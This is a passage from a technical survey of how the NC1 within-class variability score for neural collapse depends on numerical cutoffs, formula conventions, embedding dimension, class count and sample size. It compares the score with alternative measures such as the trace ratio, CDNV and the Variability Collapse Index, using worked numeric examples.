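If a classifier's weight vectors lie in the class-mean subspace, as NC3 requires, feature variation outside that subspace doesn't affect its outputs. Leaving out the third axis is therefore reasonable when the NC1 score is used to predict that classifier's behaviour. The omission matters more when the score is used as evidence for the property NC1.

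An ordinary loss does not force the spread outside the class-mean subspace to vanish. Xu and Liu prove that when d exceeds K and each class has at least two examples, some other set of features has the same loss and the same Σ_B but an arbitrarily large within-class covariance. K weight vectors span at most K dimensions, so some direction is perpendicular to all of them. Moving two examples of a class equal distances in opposite directions along it changes neither the scores nor the class mean. The theorem allows a penalty on the weights but none on the features, so it does not conflict with proofs that a penalty on the features produces full collapse. In their ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, scatter grew outside the class-mean subspace while it shrank inside, as the theorem permits.

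Multiplying all features by an invertible matrix does not change the best loss that an unpenalised linear classifier can reach, since the classifier's weights can include the inverse of the matrix. The NC1 score, however, stays the same only if the matrix acts separately on the class-mean subspace and on the directions perpendicular to it. Rotating, rescaling or stretching the features within the subspace does not change the score, which is another reason why a low score cannot confirm the simplex shape.

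Xu and Liu give a two-dimensional case where the score does change. The class means vary only along the first axis, with a variance of 1, and the features scatter around their class means with a variance of 1 along each axis. Without the factor 1/K, the score is 1. Adding each feature's second coordinate to its first leaves the differences between class means unchanged, but it raises the variance of the scatter along the first axis to 2, so the score doubles to 2. A linear classifier could subtract the second coordinate again and perform as well as before. The score can therefore overstate the noise that limits a classifier, because it ignores information outside the class-mean subspace that could cancel noise inside it.

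*Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022) tests a theoretical model in which one layer of features is a linear function of another. Because linear maps have a limited effect on the NC1 score, the model implies similar scores at both layers. In trained networks, however, the score falls steadily from layer to layer. Tirer and Bruna concluded that a purely linear model could not describe this effect of depth and added a nonlinear step between the layers.

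### Which eigenvalues count as zero

Rounding error turns most zero eigenvalues of Σ_B into small nonzero numbers. Suppose that the third eigenvalue in the example, which should be zero, comes out as 10⁻⁷ and the program inverts it along with the others. The third axis then adds 0.5/10⁻⁷, or five million, to the sum, and the score rises from 0.033 to about 1.7 million.

Numerical libraries guard against this by treating eigenvalues below a cutoff as zero. Xu and Liu note that the default routine in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a cutoff, but that users must still choose a suitable value by hand because it can vary with the architecture, dataset and training algorithm. One alternative is to keep only the min(K−1, d) largest eigenvalues, since Σ_B cannot have more non-zero ones. It also helps to take the singular values of M directly instead of forming Σ_B first,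 because each eigenvalue of Σ_B is a squared singular value divided by K, and squaring pushes small values towards the level of the rounding error.

Neither precaution resolves how to treat a genuine but tiny eigenvalue. We can see its effect by flattening the triangle in the example, moving the second and third class means towards each other, to (−1, s, 0) and (−1, −s, 0), while keeping Σ_W the same.

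| Distance between the two class means | Second eigenvalue of Σ_B | Its term in the sum | NC1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.11 | 0.002 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.017 |

The score rises five-hundredfold as the two classes approach each other, then drops to its lowest value when their means coincide, because the pseudo-inverse discards any direction whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. A cutoff of 0.01 would also discard the direction in the fourth row, giving the nearly merged classes half the score of the well-separated triangle.

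Xu and Liu treat the inflation as numerical instability, and cite a thousand-class network whose 999th eigenvalue was only about 0.002. The table suggests that this is only partly right. At a distance of 0.11, the two classes overlap almost entirely, because their features have a standard deviation of 0.32 along the same axis, so a high score is correct. Their objection is stronger with a thousand classes, where one weak direction out of 999 can outweigh all the others in a score that readers take as a summary of the whole network. The within-class variance along the weak direction also matters, since a tiny eigenvalue does little harm if the variance there is equally tiny. A score computed with an unstated cutoff is hard to interpret when the smallest eigenvalues are far below the rest.

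### Conventions that change the number

Papers that appear to use the same formula can differ in details such as the factor 1/K. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) both keep this factor. He and Su, who call the trace "separation fuzziness" and compute it after every layer of a network, omit it, as do Xu and Liu. With a hundred classes, omitting it makes the score a hundred times larger.

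*Imbalance Trouble* (2022) keeps the 1/K factor but computes both covariances as sums instead of averages. With n examples in every class, the sum in Σ_W runs over all Kn examples and the sum in Σ_B over only K classes, so the score is n times larger. At 5,000 examples per class, a score of 0.033 would become 167.

The score also depends on whether Σ_B is centred. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, compute Σ_B without subtracting the global mean from the class means, which adds $\mu_G\mu_G^\top$ to the usual matrix. The two versions agree if the global mean is zero, but it is not zero in the many networks that apply a ReLU just before the classifier, because their features have no negative entries. The uncentred score can be higher or lower than the centred one. If the global mean lies in the subspace spanned by the centred class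 means, the extra term increases the apparent between-class variation and lowers the score. If it lies outside that subspace, the extra term adds a direction to the sum, so the score includes within-class scatter that the centred version leaves out.

Some papers also use the label NC1 for a different quantity, the trace ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) proposed it as easier to analyse mathematically, and *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024), *Neural Collapse Dynamics* and *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* adopted it. The trace ratio includes scatter in every direction. The three-class example, with six examples per class, gives a different number under almost every convention:

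| Convention | Value |
|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_WΣ_B†)/K, with averages and a centred Σ_B | 0.033 |
| Without the factor 1/K | 0.10 |
| Sums instead of averages | 0.20 |
| Uncentred Σ_B, global mean at (2, 0, 0) | 0.022 |
| Uncentred Σ_B, global mean at (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 |
| Trace ratio | 0.175 |

When classes differ in size, the score also depends on how they are weighted. Suppose one class has 90 examples with mean 0 and variance 1 on a line, and another has 10 examples with mean 10 and variance 4. If every class counts equally, Σ_W is 2.5, Σ_B is 25 and the score is 0.05. He and Su weight each class by its share of the data and measure from the mean of all examples, which gives a Σ_W of 1.3, a Σ_B of 9 and, after division by K, a score of 0.072. *Imbalance Trouble* mixes the two approaches. It counts every example equally in Σ_W and every class equally in Σ_B, and its global mean is the plain average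 of the class means. With its sums replaced by averages, this mixture gives 0.026. The highest of these scores is almost three times the lowest, and only the class-balanced version gives the noisier small class the same weight in Σ_W as the large one.

The choice of examples matters at least as much as the formula. The 2020 paper computed its score on the training images and trained its networks without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images), so each network had seen exactly the images it was measured on. With augmentation, each image yields a different feature on every pass, and a score computed on augmented images includes that extra scatter. Xu and Liu trained with augmentation but switched it off for the measurement, resizing and centre-cropping the images as at test time. Dropout, which sets random entries of a layer to zero during training, also adds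 scatter if left on during the measurement. The 2020 paper removed it from the networks that had it.

For test images, one must also choose whether to measure deviations from the class means of the test set or those of the training set. Suppose that in the three-class example each class's test mean lies 0.5 from its training mean, within the plane of the triangle, and the scatter is unchanged. Using the training means then adds 0.25/6, or 0.042, to a score of 0.033. This increase comes entirely from the shift in the class means.

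The score can also be computed on classes that the network was not trained on. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and computed the score on a related set, CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. In this case K is 10 and the labels are those of CIFAR-10. A low score means that the features group the new classes tightly, whether or not the network has collapsed on its own training data.

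## How the score depends on embedding dimension, class count and sample size

Equally tight classes can get very different NC1 scores, even under the same conventions, because the score also depends on the embedding dimension d, the class count K and the number of examples per class n. These sometimes change the score by a factor of a hundred or more. The formulas below are original calculations from the definition of the score, except for results credited to named papers.

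### The score of a noisy simplex

Suppose the centred class means form an exact simplex, each with length α, and the features of every class scatter around their mean equally in all d directions, with total variance s². The within-class variance along any single direction is then s²/d.

The between-class variance follows from the Gram matrix of the simplex. For centred means of length α, its non-zero eigenvalues all equal α²K/(K−1). The matrix $MM^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and Σ_B is that matrix divided by K, so the class means have a variance of α²/(K−1) along each of K−1 directions. The score adds up K−1 identical ratios and divides by K:

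$$\frac{1}{K}\,(K-1)\,\frac{s^2/d}{\alpha^2/(K-1)} = \frac{(K-1)^2\,s^2}{K\,d\,\alpha^2} \qquad (d \ge K-1)$$

The trace ratio for the same features is s²/α², regardless of K and d. In the table, s² equals α², so a typical feature is as far from its class mean as the class mean is from the global mean.

| K | d | Share of the noise inside the class-mean subspace | NC1 score | Trace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
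| 10 | 2,048 | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1 |
| 10 | 512 | 1.8% | 0.016 | 1 |
| 100 | 512 | 19% | 0.19 | 1 |
| 100 | 128 | 77% | 0.77 | 1 |

Few people would describe features this scattered as gathered at their means, even though a score of 0.004 looks like advanced collapse. The low score does reflect how well a linear classifier can separate two classes, which depends on the noise along the line between their means. In 2,048 dimensions, very little of the noise falls along any one line. In the first row, the midpoint between two class means is about 34 standard deviations from either mean.

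The class count affects the score in two ways. With more classes, the class means span more directions, so the score includes a larger share of the noise. The between-class variance is also divided among more directions, which leaves less of it in each. If D is the distance between two class means, the formula becomes 2(K−1)s²/(dD²), which grows in proportion to K−1 when the noise and the distances stay the same. The network in the third row has a score of 0.19 on its hundred classes. If we compute the score on any ten of those classes from the same features, it drops to 0.017.

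### Where the noise lies

The factor 1/d comes from the assumption that the noise spreads evenly. If a fraction f of the within-class variance lies in the class-mean subspace, the score of a simplex is

$$f\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\alpha^2}$$

When noise is spread evenly across all d dimensions, f = (K−1)/d, which gives the earlier formula. If all the noise lies in the class-mean subspace, f = 1 and the score does not depend on d. At a trace ratio of 1, it is then 0.9 for ten classes and 0.99 for a hundred. The formula also fits the three-class example from the previous section, where 0.2 of a total within-class variance of 0.7 lay in the plane of the triangle: (2/7) × (2/3) × (0.7/4) = 0.033.

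The embedding dimension therefore has no effect of its own. Adding coordinates that are always zero, or projecting the features onto a smaller subspace that still contains the centred class means, leaves the score unchanged. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports the score on raw features and after two projections based on principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Such a projection can change the score only if it removes part of the subspace spanned by the centred class means.

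Because the fraction f is unknown, the same score can correspond to very different trace ratios. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets, using squared error. On CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer had a final score of 0.034. If the class means formed an exact simplex, this score would correspond to a trace ratio of 0.038 if all the remaining scatter lay in the subspace of the means, and 17 if the scatter were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions.

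Experiments by Xu and Liu show that the ratio of d to K affects which measures appear to detect collapse. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with about fifty feature dimensions per class, the NC1 score fell during training in all three set-ups, but the trace ratio did not fall consistently. In their ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with about two dimensions per class, both measures fell. They attribute the difference to scatter outside the class-mean subspace, which makes up a smaller part of the total when d/K is small.

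*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) places a weighting matrix inside both traces of the trace ratio to discount variance that does not affect the classifier's output. Without the weighting, this variance worsens a model's score when the embedding dimension d is much larger than the class count K.

### Fewer dimensions than classes

The score ignores within-class variability in directions outside the class-mean subspace. When d is K−1 or less, there are normally no such directions, because Σ_B has full rank. The score is then also invariant to every invertible linear transformation of the features, so it cannot double under one, as it does in Xu and Liu's example. On their two small image models, which have fewer feature dimensions than classes, all the collapse measures they tested fell clearly.

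A simplex no longer fits when d is below K−1. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, worked out what replaces it under squared error, in a model that treats the features as free variables and penalises their size. The best class means are a rank-d approximation of the simplex. They have unequal lengths, but their variance is the same in all d directions. If α² now stands for their average squared length, that variance is α²/d, and the score for noise of total variance s² becomes

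$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i^\top\Sigma_W u_i}{\alpha^2/d} = \frac{d\,s^2}{K\,\alpha^2} \qquad (d \le K-1)$$

The noise need not be even here, because the directions $u_i$ cover the whole space.

The two formulas agree at d = K−1. With 100 classes and a trace ratio of 1, the score rises from 0.10 at d = 10 to 0.99 at d = 99, then falls to 0.19 at d = 512. Increasing d can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether d starts below or above K−1.

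### The score when labels carry no information

To interpret a score, we need to know its value when the features are unrelated to the labels. Suppose the features are independent Gaussian vectors with variance σ² in every direction, and we assign the labels at random, with n examples per class.

Measuring deviations from a class's own average makes its scatter look slightly too small, so the expected Σ_W is σ²(n−1)/n times the identity matrix. The class means still differ a little by chance. Each is an average of n features and has a variance of σ²/n per direction. After subtraction of the global mean, the K class means have as much freedom to vary as K−1 independent vectors, so

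$$\Sigma_B = \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\,A$$

where A is the sum of $gg^\top$ over K−1 independent Gaussian vectors g with unit variance. Statisticians call A a Wishart matrix. For Gaussian data Σ_W is independent of the class means, so the expectations multiply. The factors σ² and K cancel, and the expected score is (n−1) times the expected trace of A†.

Cook and Forzani (2011), in *On the mean and variance of the generalized inverse*, derived the expectation for a singular A. Write A as $YY^\top$, where Y is the d × (K−1) matrix of Gaussian vectors. Its non-zero eigenvalues are also those of the small matrix $Y^\top Y$, which has an ordinary inverse. The expected inverse of that matrix is the identity divided by d−K, and its trace has K−1 terms. If K is larger than d+2, A itself is invertible and its expected inverse is the identity divided by K−d−2. Therefore

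$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \begin{cases}\dfrac{(n-1)(K-1)}{d-K} & d > K\\[2ex] \dfrac{(n-1)\,d}{K-d-2} & K > d+2\end{cases}$$

With ten classes, 512 dimensions and 5,000 examples per class, the baseline score is about 90. With a hundred classes, 512 dimensions and 500 examples per class, it is 120. Reducing the dimension to 110 in the second case raises it to 4,900.

| d (K = 100, n = 500) | Score at a trace ratio of 1 | Expected score with random labels |
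|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 57 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 520 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 5,600 |
| 99 | 0.99 | infinite |
| 110 | 0.89 | 4,900 |
| 128 | 0.77 | 1,800 |
| 512 | 0.19 | 120 |
| 2,048 | 0.05 | 25 |

The middle column uses the noisy-simplex formulas, with the true class means. The right-hand column spikes near d = K because the smallest eigenvalue of A is very small there. When d is far larger than K, the K−1 random vectors are nearly perpendicular and have similar lengths, so the class means vary by about the same amount along every direction they span. When d is far smaller than K, many vectors contribute to each direction, so the variation is again fairly even. Near d = K−1, there are just enough vectors to fill the space, and by chance they almost always leave some direction with very little variation, which the score then divides by. At d = K−2, K−1 and K, very small eigenvalues are common enough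 that the expected score is infinite, although any single measurement is finite.

The spike also makes the random-label baseline less stable. By Cook and Forzani's formula for the variance of the trace, the baseline varies by about 2% between draws with ten classes and 512 dimensions, and by about 16% with a hundred classes and 110 dimensions. The formula holds only when d exceeds K+2.

Strong class structure removes the spike, because class means that form a simplex have the same large variance in every direction of their subspace. A trained network with d close to K could still have a few weak directions in which its class means differ little more than random averages would. Thousand-class networks with 1,024-dimensional features have d close to K. At 50 examples per class, their random-label baseline is about 2,000, compared with 47 at 2,048 dimensions.

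### Small samples lower the score

The baseline is proportional to n−1, so with few examples per class it can be small enough to be mistaken for collapse. Five examples from each of ten classes, in 512 dimensions and with random labels, have an expected score of 0.07. The score is this low because a linear classifier can fit any labelling of so few points in 512 dimensions, and the least-squares classifier underlying the score does so almost exactly. With a single example per class, every feature is its own class mean, so the score is zero.

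When the classes do differ, sampling error in the class means still inflates the apparent between-class variance. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* gives a formula for the trace ratio of Gaussian classes whose centres have equal lengths and equal angles. In the present notation it is

$$\frac{n-1}{n\,\alpha^2/s^2 + 1 - 1/K}$$

For large n this tends to the true ratio s²/α². With no signal it is K(n−1)/(K−1), or about 5,600 for ten classes of 5,000 examples, whatever the dimension. The formula amounts to multiplying the true ratio by

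$$\frac{(n-1)/n}{1+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n\,\alpha^2}}$$

When the embedding dimension d is much larger than the class count K and the within-class noise is equal in every direction, estimating the NC1 score from n examples per class divides it by approximately 1 + s²/(nα²). Here s² is the total within-class variance and α is the distance from each class mean to the global mean. The reduction is negligible when s²/α² is small compared with n. With ten classes, 512 dimensions and s² ten times α², the score is 0.158 for unlimited data, 0.155 at 500 examples per class, 0.13 at 50 and 0.045 at 5. The score falls most for weakly collapsed features, so a small sample can hide the difference between a well-collapsed network and a poorly collapsed one.

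### Real features are not spread evenly

The random-label formula for K > d+2 holds for Gaussian features with any invertible covariance, because an invertible transformation can give the features equal variance in every direction without changing the score. The formula for d > K requires the features to have equal variance in every direction already. Cook and Forzani could not find a succinct expression for the mean of the pseudo-inverse when the variance is unequal.

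A rough substitute works when K is small. If the features have covariance Σ, the baseline is approximately (n−1)(K−1)/d_eff, where the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

The effective dimension d_eff equals the embedding dimension d when the features vary equally in all directions, and is smaller when they vary more in some directions than in others. The approximation requires d_eff to be much larger than the number of classes K.

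Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measured the score before training and in the terminal phase, averaging over ten random starts. Their results show how misleading the nominal dimension can be. The last column gives the value of the even-variance formula for their K, d and n.

| Dataset | K | n | Score before training | Score after training | Baseline for evenly spread features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
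| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 5,000 | 1.25 | 0.004 | 11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 6,000 | 2.85 | 0.002 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 12 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the untrained networks scored worse than the baseline for features with no class information, probably because an untrained network concentrates its feature variance in a few directions. An effective dimension of 100 instead of 4,096 would raise the CIFAR-10 baseline from 11 to roughly 450. Trained networks do not necessarily use the full width either. In the terminal phase of training, between 24% and 56% of the last hidden layer's units, depending on the dataset, were inactive for every example of a given class.

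The trained scores also did not rise with K as they would for a noisy simplex. At equal trace ratios and with evenly spread noise, CIFAR-100 should score about twelve times higher than CIFAR-10, but it scored 26 times lower. The two runs differ in K, n and the images used, and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not vary n separately, so their data cannot separate these causes. The CIFAR-100 result also needs some caution, because their table shows a fall of about 37,000-fold, while in the text they describe the falls as two to three orders of magnitude.

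### Experiments that vary the feature dimension

Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with feature dimensions d above and below K−1 = 9, using squared error in some runs and cross-entropy in others. They plotted the NC1 score through training and report collapse in every setting. Under squared error, however, networks with d below 9 fitted the training images less well and were less accurate on test images. Cross-entropy networks performed about the same at every dimension.

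Zhou and colleagues also measured a cosine margin for each training image. After centring the features and weights, they took the cosine between the image's feature and its own class's weight vector, then subtracted the largest cosine between that feature and any other class's weight vector. An image with a margin of zero lies on the boundary between two classes. Under squared error, more training images lay on a boundary as d dropped further below 9.

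Features can collapse while accuracy suffers, as a four-class example shows. If d is 1, the theorem of Zhou and colleagues allows class means at 1, 1, −1 and −1, up to scale, because this arrangement has the same loss as any other best rank-one approximation. Every feature can sit exactly at its class mean, which makes the score zero, yet the first two classes coincide and so do the last two. A classifier can then only guess between the two classes in each pair. This can happen because squared error rewards total between-class variance, even when some classes overlap.

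*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studied networks that learn new classes in stages while still training on a sample of old data. It split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes and inserted a 10-dimensional layer before the classifier. Variability collapse and the alignment between features and classifier persisted, but the angles between class means varied widely, as they must when 100 means share 10 dimensions.

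Other experiments change the width of the whole network, which changes d along with the number of weights. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error, and recorded the epoch at which the trace ratio fell below 0.01. Three runs at each width gave these averages:

| Width of the hidden layers | Parameters | Epoch at which the trace ratio fell below 0.01 |
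|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.15 million | 383 |
| 256 | 0.53 million | 327 |
| 512 | 2.10 million | 310 |
| 1,024 | 8.39 million | 257 |

The earlier collapse of wide networks is not an artefact of dividing by d, because it was measured with the trace ratio, which has no such factor. A fixed threshold on the NC1 score would have favoured the wide networks automatically, since evenly spread noise at the same trace ratio gives a score eight times lower in 1,024 dimensions than in 128. The effect could still come from the extra parameters in the earlier layers. In three-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) similarly found that widening that layer, which is not the feature layer, strengthened the collapse of the final features late in training.

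*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* predicts that each layer multiplies the trace ratio by a constant factor slightly below one, and that this factor is closer to one in wider networks. At large width, the total reduction depends only on the ratio of depth to width, so doubling the width requires doubling the depth to achieve the same compression. This differs from the MNIST result but does not contradict it, because the law describes how the trace ratio changes from layer to layer in an idealised trained linear network, while the MNIST sweep counts the epochs a nonlinear network needs to reach a threshold.

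### When two scores are comparable

Within one training run K, d and n stay constant, so scores from different epochs are comparable. Comparisons between networks or datasets need the same K, d and n, and they should use the same kind of data. Training and test scores come from different images and also differ in sample size. CIFAR-10, for example, has 5,000 training images per class but only 1,000 test images, so drawing 1,000 training images from each class removes the difference in sample size.

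Comparisons between datasets cannot always match embedding dimension, class count and sample size. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) attributes the results of the 2020 study to task difficulty. In that study, the final within-class variability relative to between-class variability was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST, but above 1 on a subsample of ImageNet with 600 images per class. The datasets also differ in class count and feature dimension (512 for MNIST and 2,048 for ImageNet). With evenly spread noise and equal trace ratios, these two differences alone would make the ImageNet score 31 times higher. That leaves a factor of more than 300 for other causes, so difficulty probably matters, but its effect is smaller than the difference in raw scores.

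A shuffled-label baseline helps when K, d or n must differ between the scores being compared. The procedure permutes the labels of the recorded features, recomputes the class means and the score, and repeats this many times. Unlike the Gaussian formula, it accounts for the real covariance of the features. The median is a better summary than the mean, particularly for a well-collapsed network, because its features lie almost entirely in K−1 dimensions, which puts the shuffled data right at the spike. A score far below this baseline shows that the features carry class information, but not that they have collapsed, because the baseline grows with n and even modest class structure scores far below it in a large sample.

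Reporting the trace ratio beside the score helps show where the noise lies. If the class means are close to a simplex, multiplying the score by K/(K−1) and dividing by the trace ratio gives the fraction f of the within-class variance that lies in the class-mean subspace. If they are far from a simplex, this calculation fails, and it is better to report the score with a pairwise measure, such as class-distance normalized variance, or one tied to the loss of a linear classifier, such as the Variability Collapse Index.

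## Other measures of within-class spread

The NC1 score omits scatter outside the class-mean subspace and becomes very large when two class means nearly coincide. Several alternatives exist, differing mainly in whether they include that scatter and how heavily they weight a close pair of classes.

The measures can all be tested on the three-class example, whose class means form an equilateral triangle around the origin, with Σ_W = diag(0.1, 0.1, 0.5) and Σ_B = diag(2, 2, 0). Its NC1 score is 0.033, and raising the last within-class variance from 0.5 to 5 does not change the score.

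### Trace ratio

The trace ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), includes scatter in every direction. In the example, raising the last variance to 5 increases the ratio from 0.7/4 = 0.175 to 5.2/4 = 1.3.

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* gives a reason for preferring the trace ratio. The trace of a covariance matrix is zero only if the whole matrix is zero, so the ratio, unlike the NC1 score, is zero only when every feature equals its class mean.

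The trace ratio also requires less information than the score. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* derives it from inner products between features alone. For equal class sizes,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)} = \frac{q_{\text{self}}-q_{\text{class}}}{q_{\text{class}}-q_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{self}}$ is the average squared length of a feature, $q_{\text{class}}$ is the average inner product between two examples of the same class (counting each example with itself), and $q_{\text{all}}$ is the average inner product over all pairs of examples. In the example these are 4.7, 4 and 0. The formula lets us study infinitely wide networks, whose features can't be listed but whose inner products have a known formula.

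### Class-distance normalized variance

The trace ratio pools all classes, so it can hide one badly separated pair. Class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) compares classes two at a time. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, defined it as

$$V_{jk} = \frac{s_j^2+s_k^2}{2\,\|\mu_j-\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $s_k^2$ is the total variance of class k around its mean, and averaged it over all pairs of classes. In the example every pair has a squared distance of 12, so CDNV is 0.7/12, or 0.058. With the last variance at 5, it rises to 0.43.

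CDNV can be used to bound the error of the nearest-mean rule. A feature of class j can lie closer to $\mu_k$ than to its own mean only if it deviates from its own mean by at least half the distance between the two means. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most $4s_j^2/\|\mu_j-\mu_k\|^2$, which is four times the pair's CDNV when both classes have the same variance. The bound is loose because it must also hold when all the scatter lies along the line between the means. In the example, the bound is 23% for each pair, although the nearest-mean rule makes no mistakes.

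Galanti and colleagues called their definition essentially the same as the 2020 one and chose it because it simplifies the theory. The three-class example shows that the two can differ when scatter grows outside the class-mean subspace. The follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), notes that the original property requires only that the average within-class variance tend to zero, and that CDNV then also tends to zero only if the class means stay well apart, as NC2 implies for properly normalised features.

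If all classes have the same variance, the average CDNV is at least (K−1)/(2K) times the trace ratio, with equality exactly when all class means are equally far apart. It is therefore about half the trace ratio for a simplex with many classes, and a much larger value indicates that some class means are unusually close together. For language models, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) gives close pairs even more weight by dividing by a higher power of the distance.

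### Cosine class separation

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared networks trained with nine different losses, and used angles instead of distances. The cosine distance between two features is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Let $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ be its average over pairs from the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ its average over all pairs. Class separation is then

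$$1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

It equals 1 when all features of a class point in the same direction and features of different classes point in different directions. In the three-class example it is 0.88, and it falls to 0.65 when the last variance is 5.

This measure is a trace ratio in another form. For unit vectors, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, and the average squared distance between two points in a set is twice the set's total variance. So after we scale every feature vector to length 1, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ equals Tr(Σ_W) and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ equals Tr(Σ_T). If R is the trace ratio of the scaled features, class separation equals 1/(1+R).

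The scaling discards each feature's length, so two classes at (1, 0) and (3, 0) have no class separation, although a linear classifier can tell them apart. The measure also depends on the position of the origin, since adding the same vector to every feature changes the angles between them. The trace ratio and CDNV use only differences between features, so this shift does not affect them.

### Numerical and effective rank

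Rank measures count the directions that a class occupies. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* defines numerical rank as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{\|H_k\|_F^2}{\|H_k\|_2^2}$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix whose columns are the features of class k. The numerator is the sum of its squared singular values and the denominator is the largest of them. The features keep their class mean, so a fully collapsed class has a numerical rank of 1, with all its features on a single line through the origin.

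In the example, the average squared size of each class's features is 4.1 along the class mean, 0.1 along the other axis of the plane and 0.5 along the third axis, so the numerical rank is 4.7/4.1, or 1.15. Raising the variance along the third axis to 5 increases the numerical rank to 1.84, but raising it to 500 lowers the rank to 1.01, because the third axis then accounts for nearly all of the total. A value near 1 can therefore mean either a tight class or one with very large scatter in a single direction.

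Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, used effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

They computed it for the covariance of the class means and for the covariance of each class around its own mean. The between-class version is a sound test of NC2 because it reaches K−1 only if the class means vary equally in K−1 directions, and centred class means with this property always form a simplex.

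The within-class effective rank is a poor test of NC1 because it does not change when the scatter shrinks uniformly. Koromilas and colleagues give its ideal value as 0, but it is the exponential of an entropy, so it is never below 1. It can also fall as the scatter grows. In the three-class example, it drops from 2.2 to 1.2 when the last variance rises from 0.5 to 5, because the scatter becomes more concentrated in one direction. On CIFAR-10, two of their training methods both had a within-class effective rank of 9.0, but a separate measure of how far apart examples of the same class lay was 0.59 for one and 0.10 for the other.

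### The Variability Collapse Index

In 2023, Xu and Liu sought a measure that matches what a linear classifier can do with the features. They started from the linear probe, a linear classifier fit to the features of a network whose other layers stay fixed. The probe is invariant to every invertible linear map of the features, but the NC1 score, the trace ratio and the cosine distance are not.

They first worked out the best loss under squared error. With the global mean at the origin, the loss splits into one part that depends on the weights W and another that depends on the bias b:

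$$L = \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(W\Sigma_TW^\top)-\tfrac1K\mathrm{Tr}(WM) + \tfrac12\|b\|^2-\tfrac1K\mathbf{1}^\top b+\tfrac12$$

The features enter this expression only through Σ_T and the matrix M of centred class means. The best bias is 1/K for every class, and it brings the last three terms to (K−1)/(2K). The best weights are those in Webb and Lowe's formula, $W = \frac1K M^\top\Sigma_T^\dagger$. Since $MM^\top = K\Sigma_B$, they turn the first term into Tr(Σ_T†Σ_B)/(2K) and the second into minus twice that amount, which gives

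$$\min L = \frac{K-1}{2K}-\frac{1}{2K}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^\dagger\Sigma_B)$$

For a fixed number of classes, the best loss depends on a single number. Xu and Liu proved that this trace is at most the rank of Σ_B and that fully collapsed features attain the maximum. They rescaled it to define the Variability Collapse Index (VCI):

$$\text{VCI} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^\dagger\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)}$$

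When Σ_B has rank K−1, the best probe's loss is exactly VCI × (K−1)/(2K). A classifier that ignores the features and outputs 1/K for every class has a loss of (K−1)/(2K), so VCI is the fraction of this loss that remains with the best probe. In the example, Σ_T is diag(2.1, 2.1, 0.5), the trace is 2 × 2/2.1 = 1.905, and VCI is 0.048. Raising the last variance to 5 changes only the third diagonal entry of Σ_T, where Σ_B is zero, so VCI stays at 0.048.

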